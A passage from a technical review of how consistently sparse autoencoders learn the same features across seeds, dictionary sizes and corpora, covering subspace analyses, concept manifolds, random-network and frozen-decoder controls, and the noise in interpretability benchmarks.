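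Dead features, which never activate, may explain the reversal. Training does little to move such a feature from its random starting direction, so it will rarely match a feature from another run, but the PW-MCC still includes it. Song and colleagues found many similarities near zero in their ReLU SAEs and attribute them to dead features. If live features had an average cosine of 0.9 and dead ones the chance level of 0.15, 57% of the dictionary would have to be dead to produce an overall score of 0.47. A share that large may be plausible, since about 44% of the dictionary had died in Braun and colleagues' ReLU SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an extra loss term to revive unused features.

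This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and comparing only live features would test it. The explanation would also need to account for the rise in JumpReLU's score from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma. For now, a claim that one design is more stable than another is safe only if it specifies the network, the sparsity level and the treatment of dead features.

### More text and different text

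Longer training makes more features stable, but some seem to stay unstable however long it runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK design on amounts of data ranging from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early and then flattened out at about 8%, only slightly below its level at 1 billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, though more and more slowly.

Reconstruction is a poor guide to when features have settled, because it gets close to its final level long before the features stop changing. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference trained on 500 million. But hardly any of their features passed the strict matching test against the reference, and only 29% did after 50 million tokens. Two full-length runs would not agree perfectly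 either, so these match rates should be compared with a ceiling somewhere below 100%.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data would be enough. Take one SAE trained on all the available activations and another trained on a fixed random fraction of them. As the total grows, their features converge, provided that:

- both SAEs have the same training objective;
- the loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution;
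- training finds the best solution;
- all the best solutions share one dictionary, up to the order of the features.

The plateau at 8% suggests that at least one of the last two conditions fails for TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The experiment doesn't show whether training keeps getting stuck, there are several equally good dictionaries, or both. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, which gives some support to the second possibility.

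The choice of text matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. Random samples gave better reconstruction, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe the features learned from varied samples more accurately. Switching to a different corpus is a bigger change, since an SAE trained only on children's stories has no examples from which to learn a feature for legal citations. On GPT-2, at least, changing the corpus seems to alter the dictionary more than changing the seed does.

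Dictionaries trained on different corpora may disagree because each suits the activations it learned from, so the disagreement is not necessarily a fault. But the published recurrence rates do not measure the effect of changing the corpus. Paulo and Belrose used the same text in the same order, and Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the order in which they sampled activations. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the data. A researcher who trains an SAE on a different corpus should probably expect fewer matches than these rates suggest.

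### What a change of seed can measure

Refitting with a new seed is a good way to compare training recipes and to check a feature before basing an argument on it. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable average over a whole dictionary. More are needed for a single feature, because three runs give only two comparisons, too few to distinguish a feature that recurs half the time from one that recurs almost always.

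On the same layer of GPT-2, the unstable share ranged from 0.3% to 11.8% depending on the SAE's design and sparsity. The recurrence rate is therefore not a property of the network, and neither figure measures how much of GPT-2's internal structure is well defined.

High recurrence is also weak evidence that the network uses the features, because all the runs share the same loss and biases. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution. Every seed might therefore learn a "blue square" feature, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

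## Individual features and the spaces they span

A feature can disappear when an SAE is retrained because the new SAE misses that part of the activation space, or because it covers the same part with different directions. In the second case, both SAEs locate the network's information in the same part of the space but divide it into different features.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing subspaces. The subspace spanned by a group of features contains every vector we can build by adding and subtracting multiples of their directions. Any two non-parallel directions span a plane, and infinitely many other pairs span the same plane.

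### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose a network represents the hour of the day on a circle, with activation vectors spread evenly around it. The first run covers the circle with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second run learns (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees.

If two features can be active at once, both dictionaries reconstruct every hour perfectly. The first needs one feature for the point (1, 0), while the second needs two, since (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0). At the point (0.5, 0.87), the second needs one feature and the first needs two. The two dictionaries have the same average activity over the circle, so they have equal reconstruction error and equal sparsity penalties. But no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Matching at the usual threshold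 of 0.7 would therefore find no recurring features, even though the features from both runs span the same plane.

Sparsity can determine the axes only if some axes describe the data more sparsely than others. If the network represented just three hours, 120 degrees apart, a dictionary with one feature pointing at each hour would need only one active feature per input, fewer than any rotated version.

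### Measuring the shared space

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 SAEs on GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. They first asked how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. Counting the dimensions of their span would not help, because a little noise in each direction makes almost any large set span the whole space. They used the effective rank instead, which gives less weight to dimensions that the set barely enters:

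1. Put the directions of the chosen features side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the set extends along a series of perpendicular axes.
2. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. Compute exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, because the set lies mostly along one axis. Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size:

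| Features | Effective rank ÷ 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| No match in the 95 other runs | 0.587 | 451 |
| Match in at most 4 runs | 0.649 | 498 |
| Match in at least 91 runs | 0.808 | 621 |
| Match in all 95 runs | 0.804 | 617 |

The sets being compared must be the same size because effective rank grows with the number of directions. A standard result on random matrices implies that 768 random directions would score about 0.80 in this space, and 2,000 would score about 0.94. The unstable features are therefore 20% to 27% more concentrated than the stable ones, but they still spread over 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

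They next tested whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same dimensions. They took the r leading axes of the unstable features in run a, projected the unstable features of run s onto them, and measured how much of the squared length remained:

share retained = ‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

Here Xₛ holds the directions from run s, and Pₐ is the projection onto run a's axes. If the axes of run a account for the features of run s about as well as run s's own axes do, the two runs share a subspace. The axes reportedly transferred accurately for both stable and unstable features.

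A high share can also arise by chance. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains that a vector projected onto a random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps about r/d of its squared length. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) states that r/d is the exact average and that large departures from it become exponentially rarer as r grows. A random subspace with 498 of the 768 dimensions would therefore retain about 65% of the squared length of any run's features, and one with 77 dimensions would retain about 10%. The test is most informative when r is small, because chance then contributes little. Gerasimov and colleagues plot this baseline for their simulated data but not for GPT-2.

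A layer's activations usually vary much more along some axes than others, and every SAE on that layer has to cover the high-variance axes. Two sets of features could share a subspace, and score well above r/d, for that reason alone. A stricter baseline would measure how well the leading axes of run a's stable features, or of the activations themselves, account for the unstable features of run s.

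Another of their results partly answers this objection. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features in one run from their directions alone, then applied it to another run. It did about as well on the second run as on the first, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.73 for features with no match and 0.67 under a looser definition of instability. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2 or less. Because the classifier has to separate unstable features from other features of the same layer, strong axes common to both groups cannot explain its success. However, a linear classifier detects a tendency to lean in one particular direction, which does not show that the features share a whole subspace.

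Unstable features therefore probably come from a region that recurs between runs. But the region is so large that sharing it is only weak evidence that individual features match. In 498 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.045, so the features of two runs could be completely unrelated within the region and never reach a cosine of 0.7.

### Features planted in a plane

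To test whether a small shared subspace can make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. They drew 80 without restriction and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight of these directions, of which 1.6 on average came from the plane. They trained TopK SAEs on these vectors, using several seeds.

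The SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly in every run. Features from the planar group reappeared with probability of only about 0.25 and matched the planted directions poorly. But together they had a low effective rank, and the subspaces they spanned in different runs were clearly more similar than random ones. The results followed the same pattern when Gerasimov and colleagues changed the number of shared dimensions and the sparsity.

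In the circle example, twenty directions are far more than are needed to reach every point in the plane. Many smaller or rotated sets can reach the same points, so the individual directions are hard to determine.

However, rotation within the plane cannot be the full explanation. A match can lie up to 46 degrees to either side of a feature, a range that covers about a quarter of the circle. If a second run scattered 20 directions at random around the plane, the chance that none fell within 46 degrees of a given feature would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so nearly every feature would count as recurring. A rate of 0.25 suggests that many of the learned features point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they blend planar directions with some of the other 80.

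Rotation within a shared subspace is a better explanation for unmatched features when the subspace has more dimensions. The chance that two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 is 25% in two dimensions, 15% in three and about 0.8% in ten. So a shared subspace of ten or more dimensions could hold many features that never match, while in a plane a few features are enough to match most directions.

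A further experiment shows that the planted directions were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the stable features' contribution. Each remainder should be close to one planted direction plus some error. They clustered the remainders and put the cluster centres into the dictionary, which brought the planar features much closer to the planted ones. The method requires knowing how many directions to look for, and nobody knows this for a real network. When they fixed the new directions and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction did not improve. If the true directions reconstruct the data no better than the wrong ones, training will not favour them.

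The simulation shows that a low-dimensional group of features is enough to produce instability in an SAE whose other features are stable. It cannot show that GPT-2 contains such a group, because Gerasimov and colleagues built the group into the simulation. Unstable features in a real network could also come from training that gets stuck, or from patterns too rare to learn reliably. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model comes from a low-dimensional group.

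An intervention on a real network would be stronger evidence. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) performed one on a different kind of feature, "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They deleted the subspace spanned by these features from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equally large set of other features did not have this effect, so the dense features evidently came from the first subspace.

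This result for dense features does not transfer to unstable features, because unstable features tend to be rare. A researcher could apply the same design to them with some difficulty. The researcher would have to delete only the few leading axes of the unstable features, because deleting about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would remove most of the data.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

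The simulated data contained true individual directions, but a real concept may not have any. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously and found that Llama 3.1 8B represents many of them along curved shapes called manifolds. The days of the week form a circle, years form a helix, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface. The model also seems to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation vector gradually along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly.

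A circle has one degree of freedom but takes up two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can cover such a shape:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of features spans the subspace and is active for every point on the shape.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own stretch, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

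One experiment used TopK SAEs trained on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions. Each input combined four shapes, and the SAEs could use between 3 and 25 features at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more they became diluted.

On Llama, five SAE designs all tended towards dilution. The share of a shape that an SAE reproduced kept rising with the number of features, well past the number of dimensions the shape occupied. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the final digit, and so were active one year in every ten, and others that responded to the decade. Anyone looking at just one of these features would miss the helix that the years form.

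A geometric argument explains why the count rises so fast. Take a circle of radius one, and let only one feature be active at a time. A point at angle φ from the nearest direction then has an error of sin φ. To keep every error below 0.1, a direction must lie within 5.7 degrees of every point, which takes 32 directions. Halving the permitted error raises the number to 63. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a concept fills n dimensions and only k features may be active for it, with k below n, the number of directions needed is at least

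C(t/ε)^((n−k)/k)

where t is the size of the activation, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant that does not depend on the error. Once n features may be active together, n directions are enough, or n + 1 if activations cannot be negative.

Even when a few directions suffice, adding more can lower the loss under an L1 penalty. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), reproducing the point (0.71, 0.71) takes activations that sum to 1.41, while a single direction pointing at it needs an activation of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, as long as the penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the best achievable loss. They do not extend this result to TopK. The gain can be small. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), ReLU SAEs trained on a circle lowered their loss only slightly by covering it with more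 features. When the gain is small, the placement of the extra directions can largely depend on chance.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why features differ between runs, since many sets of directions can cover one shape equally well. The explanation has a difficulty with circles and other small shapes. Four evenly spaced directions place every point of a circle within 45 degrees of one of them, which is a cosine of at least 0.71. Two runs that each used four or more such directions would therefore pass the usual test however far one set was rotated against the other, and would count as stable even though their features responded to different days.

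This could help explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found hardly any unstable features in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the design for which Dalili and Mahdavi predict the most crowding. Concept manifolds probably explain instability best where a shape fills many dimensions or the SAE gives it very few directions.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different designs, using a matching method that can divide a feature among several counterparts. The features' directions agreed only weakly, and their activations on ordinary text agreed only slightly better. But the activations agreed strongly when the inputs all came from one manifold, such as sentences about different temperatures. We would expect this if the SAEs had found the same shapes and divided them up differently. However, it is limited evidence, because any SAE that reconstructs its inputs well must preserve the shape somewhere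 in its activations. The comparison also varied the design rather than the seed, so it provides only indirect evidence about refitting.

### Splitting and combining as the dictionary grows

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. Leask and colleagues used this to ask whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on layer 8 of GPT-2 and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

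Adding a larger SAE's features to a smaller one, as described earlier, also tested whether the smaller SAE was complete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 when this feature was active and 2.70 when it was inactive, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE. The gap between the two SAEs widened from 0.48 to 0.77 when the feature was active, so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether.

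Some of the features that duplicated what the smaller SAE already had were narrower versions of a single feature, like the date features described earlier. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them.

Leask and colleagues examined these combinations with a "meta-SAE", which takes the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE as its data instead of activation vectors. It rewrites each feature direction as a sum of a few directions from its own dictionary of 2,304, using four on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. To check that the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20%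 for guessing.

This is good evidence that many features in large SAEs are not atomic, but the parts they split into may not be atomic either. The meta-SAE reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions, and its own sparsity rule affects how it divides them. Leask and colleagues say that their methods identify neither canonical units nor the right dictionary size, and they suggest choosing the size to suit the task. Agreement between seeds would not show that a feature is atomic, since every run at a given size may learn the same combination.

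Combination could also make features unstable at a fixed dictionary size, even without a manifold. If the dictionary in the example with three colours and three shapes has seven places, six go to the individual colours and shapes, which leaves one for a combination such as "blue square". If all nine combinations are equally common, each is an equally good fit for the last place, and two runs will learn the same one only one time in nine. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of those for "blue" and "square", and the same holds for the other combinations, so the seven features span the same six-dimensional subspace even when the seventh feature differs between runs.

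Researchers could distinguish this cause from the others by reconstructing each unstable feature from as few features of another run as possible. If the feature is a combination of stable features, two or three of them should be enough. If it is one of many directions covering a shared shape, the features that reconstruct it best should be unstable ones from the other run. If no small set reconstructs it better than it would a random direction, the two runs share little beyond a very large subspace.

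## Random controls and tests of use

Whole dictionaries also need a comparison with random directions. When two dictionaries each have thousands of features, some directions in one will resemble some in the other by chance, and matching selects the most similar pairs. Other signs that a feature means something, such as a convincing description, also need controls, because an SAE can score well on a network that has learned nothing.

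### How similar unrelated dictionaries look

Suppose a dictionary holds m random directions in n dimensions, and we look for the best match to one given direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a standard bound: a random direction has a cosine of at least t with the given one with probability of at most exp(−nt²/2). We can therefore expect at most m · exp(−nt²/2) directions to come that close. This number falls to one at

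t = √(2 ln m / n)

which is roughly where the best match should lie. For 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, t is 0.16. The true average is slightly lower, about 0.14, because the bound is a little generous.

The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary raises it by less than 0.01, but moving to 128 dimensions raises it to 0.39. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The mean maximum cosine between TopK runs levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level, so chance was about 0.30. An average of 0.30 would be twice the chance level on GPT-2 but no better than chance on Liu's network.

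Counts of features above a threshold need less correction for chance than averages do. At a cosine threshold of 0.7 in 768 dimensions, the expected number of chance matches is below 10⁻⁷⁰, so matches of this kind don't contribute to the recurrence rates for GPT-2. This assumes that unrelated directions spread evenly over the whole space. If the features of both runs lay mostly within the same 200 dimensions, the formula would give a chance cosine of 0.31, which is still far below the threshold but would noticeably inflate an average.

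Early in training, chance can account for almost all of an average agreement score. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares each agreement score with the score that random dictionaries get under the same procedure. When computing power was limited and the SAEs learned from a stored set of activations, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the similarity of the directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement in the features' activations and effects lagged behind. Liu similarly found that agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes through the data, although reconstruction had stopped improving by the 20th.

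The workshop paper also treats the scores of different pairs of runs as dependent. Nine runs make 36 pairs, but each run belongs to eight of them, so one odd run affects eight scores. An error bar that assumes 36 independent measurements will be too narrow.

### Features that stay near their random start

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with nearly random directions. Korznikov and colleagues tracked a JumpReLU SAE during training. After a tenth of the training steps, it explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, yet its directions still typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their random starting values. They suggest that the encoder learns to choose well among almost random directions, and that small adjustments account for the rest of the reconstruction.

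This would explain why runs with different seeds agree only at chance level early on, and how runs with the same seed could agree without having learned the same thing. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start is 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times a learned part at right angles to it. If two runs share the start and their learned parts are unrelated, their directions have a cosine of 0.8², or 0.64, with each other. If each direction instead has a cosine of 0.85 with the start, their cosine with each other is 0.72, which passes the usual test.

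Paulo and Belrose suspected this sort of false agreement in the matches between layers of Gemma 2, where every SAE had the same seed. Those SAEs may have moved further from their starting weights by the end of training, but a shared start can also lead two runs to the same local optimum. One set of Li's control SAEs reused the seeds of the trained SAEs, so Li compared each feature only with controls that had a different seed.

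The same arithmetic shows that agreement is more convincing when the runs use different seeds. Two random starting directions are almost at right angles, so only the learned parts can contribute to agreement. If both runs learn the same thing but each direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start, they will agree at only 0.36. To reach 0.7, each direction must typically have dropped to a cosine of about 0.55 with its start. The features that recur on GPT-2 have therefore moved far from their starts.

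A training recipe can also produce agreement that does not last. Some recipes reset features that have stopped activating. In Liu's experiment, resetting raised the agreement between runs to 0.888 by the tenth pass through the data, and stopping there would have made the features look very stable. Agreement then fell below the level of runs without resetting. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure, which may have pointed the reset features at the same poorly reconstructed inputs in each run.

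### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then deliberately kept parts of their SAEs random. In their "frozen decoder" SAE, the feature directions keep their random starting values while the encoder learns. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The "frozen encoder" SAE keeps the encoder's directions random and learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. If the usual quality tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, all three should score much worse than a normal SAE.

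One of these tests, sparse probing, measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. Another, causal editing, replaces some feature activations for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit changes the language model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

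| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also computed explanation scores. A language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

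Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. The soft-frozen SAE, which came closest, is also far from random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any useful direction, while the chance level in that space is 0.10. A stricter limit of 0.95 gives better evidence for their argument. It lowers the reachable cosine to 0.31, yet sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

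The causal editing results on the other layers provide little evidence either way. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on sparse probing, but scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The causal editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that changes nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. A random SAE can therefore score close to a trained one when neither can edit much.

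Even so, the experiment shows that good descriptions and useful probes are weak evidence for a feature's direction. Comparing seeds would identify the frozen decoders, because two with different seeds would agree only at the chance level of 0.10, and two soft-frozen ones would typically reach 0.36 at most. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, similarly separates the claim that a feature points in the right direction from the claim that it activates on the right inputs. With a frozen decoder and a trained encoder, a feature can activate on the right inputs without pointing in the right direction.

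Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a success. It still explained about 67% of the variance, so reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery here. When some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK may not carry over to language models, since the two designs were almost equally stable on GPT-2, and TopK's advantage disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues ran their frozen controls on Gemma.

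### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the original weights from before training. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that no token had a consistent representation.

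A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then judged from the descriptions whether highlighted tokens would activate them. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models, consistent with an earlier study in which explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers quite well.

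Random networks can produce describable features because their input already has structure. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse combination of a few directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so an SAE may still be able to find z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network can make its input look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

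The features do differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

Here π(v) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token v. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. A description like "responds to the word *dog*" is easy to get right and can correctly describe what a random network represents, so a high score is not evidence that the network learned something.

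Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same kind of control on stability. They trained SAEs with several seeds on a randomly initialised GPT-2, keeping the SAE design and settings the same. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds, but it remained large in the trained GPT-2. Explanation scores could still be high for the random network, so they would not reliably have distinguished it from the trained one.

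This is strong evidence that the recurrence on GPT-2 depends on something learned in training. But the collapse is surprising, because single-token features seem like ones that every run should find. The dictionary's size may partly explain it. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE had only 16,384 features, so each run may have learned a different selection or grouping of tokens. If so, a dictionary large enough to give every token its own feature might be fairly stable even on a random network, and stability would no longer distinguish trained networks from random ones.

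### Whether recurring features matter more

An early research update, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, speculated that recurring features were real and the rest were dead features or noise. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this idea by removing features from their main SAE on GPT-2 and measuring the damage.

Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, for each N the researchers compared the effect of setting the activations of N random stable features to zero with that of zeroing 4N random unstable ones. The frequencies differ by a factor of only about 2.4, so this choice removes more activity from the unstable group and favours finding an effect there. The researchers repeated each draw ten times, and also ran a version that rescaled each damaged reconstruction to its original length, in case the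 damage came only from shortening the vector.

The features that recur contribute most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable ones reduced it much more. Prediction accuracy followed the same pattern when the reconstruction with features removed replaced GPT-2's own activation vector.

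The reconstruction result is less surprising than it sounds, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched the groups roughly by frequency but not by strength, and stable features more often had high activations. Training minimises squared error, so every run strongly favours features that remove a lot of it. The effect on next-token prediction is more informative because the SAE's training never used it. The test also leaves out the 38% of features that recur neither almost always nor almost never, and it shows average effects, so a particular unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it.

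The two groups also respond to different things. Stable features ranged from single words to concepts that many different words can express. Unstable ones were more often about spelling or punctuation. One typical description was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar constructions of purpose. The researchers counted certain words in the descriptions that scored above 0.7:

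| Word in the description | Recurs in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Much of the change comes between the first two columns. Descriptions of features that recur in only 5% to 10% of runs mention phrases five times as often as descriptions in the first column. The spelling fragments may therefore belong to a distinct group of features that almost never recur, rather than to unstable features in general.

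The descriptions in the stable and unstable groups differ enough to predict stability. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, without being told what the labels meant, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy (the margin of error is about six points).

### Good descriptions of features that do not recur

Explanation scores tend to be higher for stable features. In the experiment on GPT-2, a perfect score was about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But the 0.7 cut-off for passing is lenient. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test with 14 passages per feature, 12 of which they chose because the feature was active there, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.86. Roughly two thirds of the unstable features, over 1,000, passed the cut-off, so a passing score is weak evidence that a feature is stable.

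Paulo and Belrose used a more demanding test, with 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not. They too found that features shared by more runs had higher scores on average, but many features that appeared in only one of their nine runs also scored well. In a comparison of two runs, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72, but one-to-one matching paired it with a feature in the other run that had a cosine of only 0.10. Another unmatched feature responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal language. Its description scored 0.91, and the cosine with its partner was 0.27.

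They selected examples that scored high in one run and low in the other, so the examples do not show how common such features are. The examples do show that a feature can be specific and easy to describe but have no counterpart of its own in another run. The citation feature is also much more than a fragment of spelling. It looks like a real but narrow pattern that has a separate feature in one dictionary but not in the other. A researcher who kept only recurring features would discard it, and one who trained a single SAE might never see it.

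### Noise in the scores themselves

These comparisons assume that the quality scores are steady enough to compare. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The study first scored one unchanged SAE five times, varying only the evaluation seed. It then used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable.

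| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most related to one concept and checks whether a probe for that concept loses more accuracy than probes for others. With 50 features removed, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. In another experiment, with 500 features removed, the score fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made them worse.

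The explanation score looks steady by comparison. The 0.02 gap between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs is just above the smallest reliable difference. However, Korznikov and colleagues measured that gap on single runs of different SAEs, where the threshold may differ. Re-scoring one SAE also leaves out the variation from training a new one.

Chanin measured that variation separately. He trained four versions of one SAE design, each with three seeds, and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between versions that he could confidently distinguish from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and none was an explanation score. On several other measures, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. A researcher who trains each version once and picks the highest score may therefore be picking a lucky seed. The measures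 were better at telling SAEs apart when the SAEs were very different from one another.

Another weakness of explanation scores is that they depend on the models that write and judge the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual method makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the scoring procedure on two language models and found that the scores did not simply reflect stable properties of the features. Chanin could not check explanation scores against known features because his artificial data contained no text to describe.

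### Where stability and explanation scores disagree

Stability tests can catch an arbitrary choice of features that looks sensible in every individual run. An SAE trained on a random network, or one with frozen random directions, can have features that activate on recognisable inputs. The descriptions from one run don't show whether another run would produce different features. Explanation scores don't show this either, however accurate the judge is, because a description can be entirely correct about a feature that the next run will not contain.

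Explanation scores can detect a recurring direction whose activations follow no recognisable pattern. Matching by decoder direction would not reveal this problem, because the direction could match perfectly across two runs. A shared seed also cannot inflate an explanation score, since the score involves only one run. But a low score may also mean that the pattern is hard to put into words, or that the model writing the description failed to identify it.

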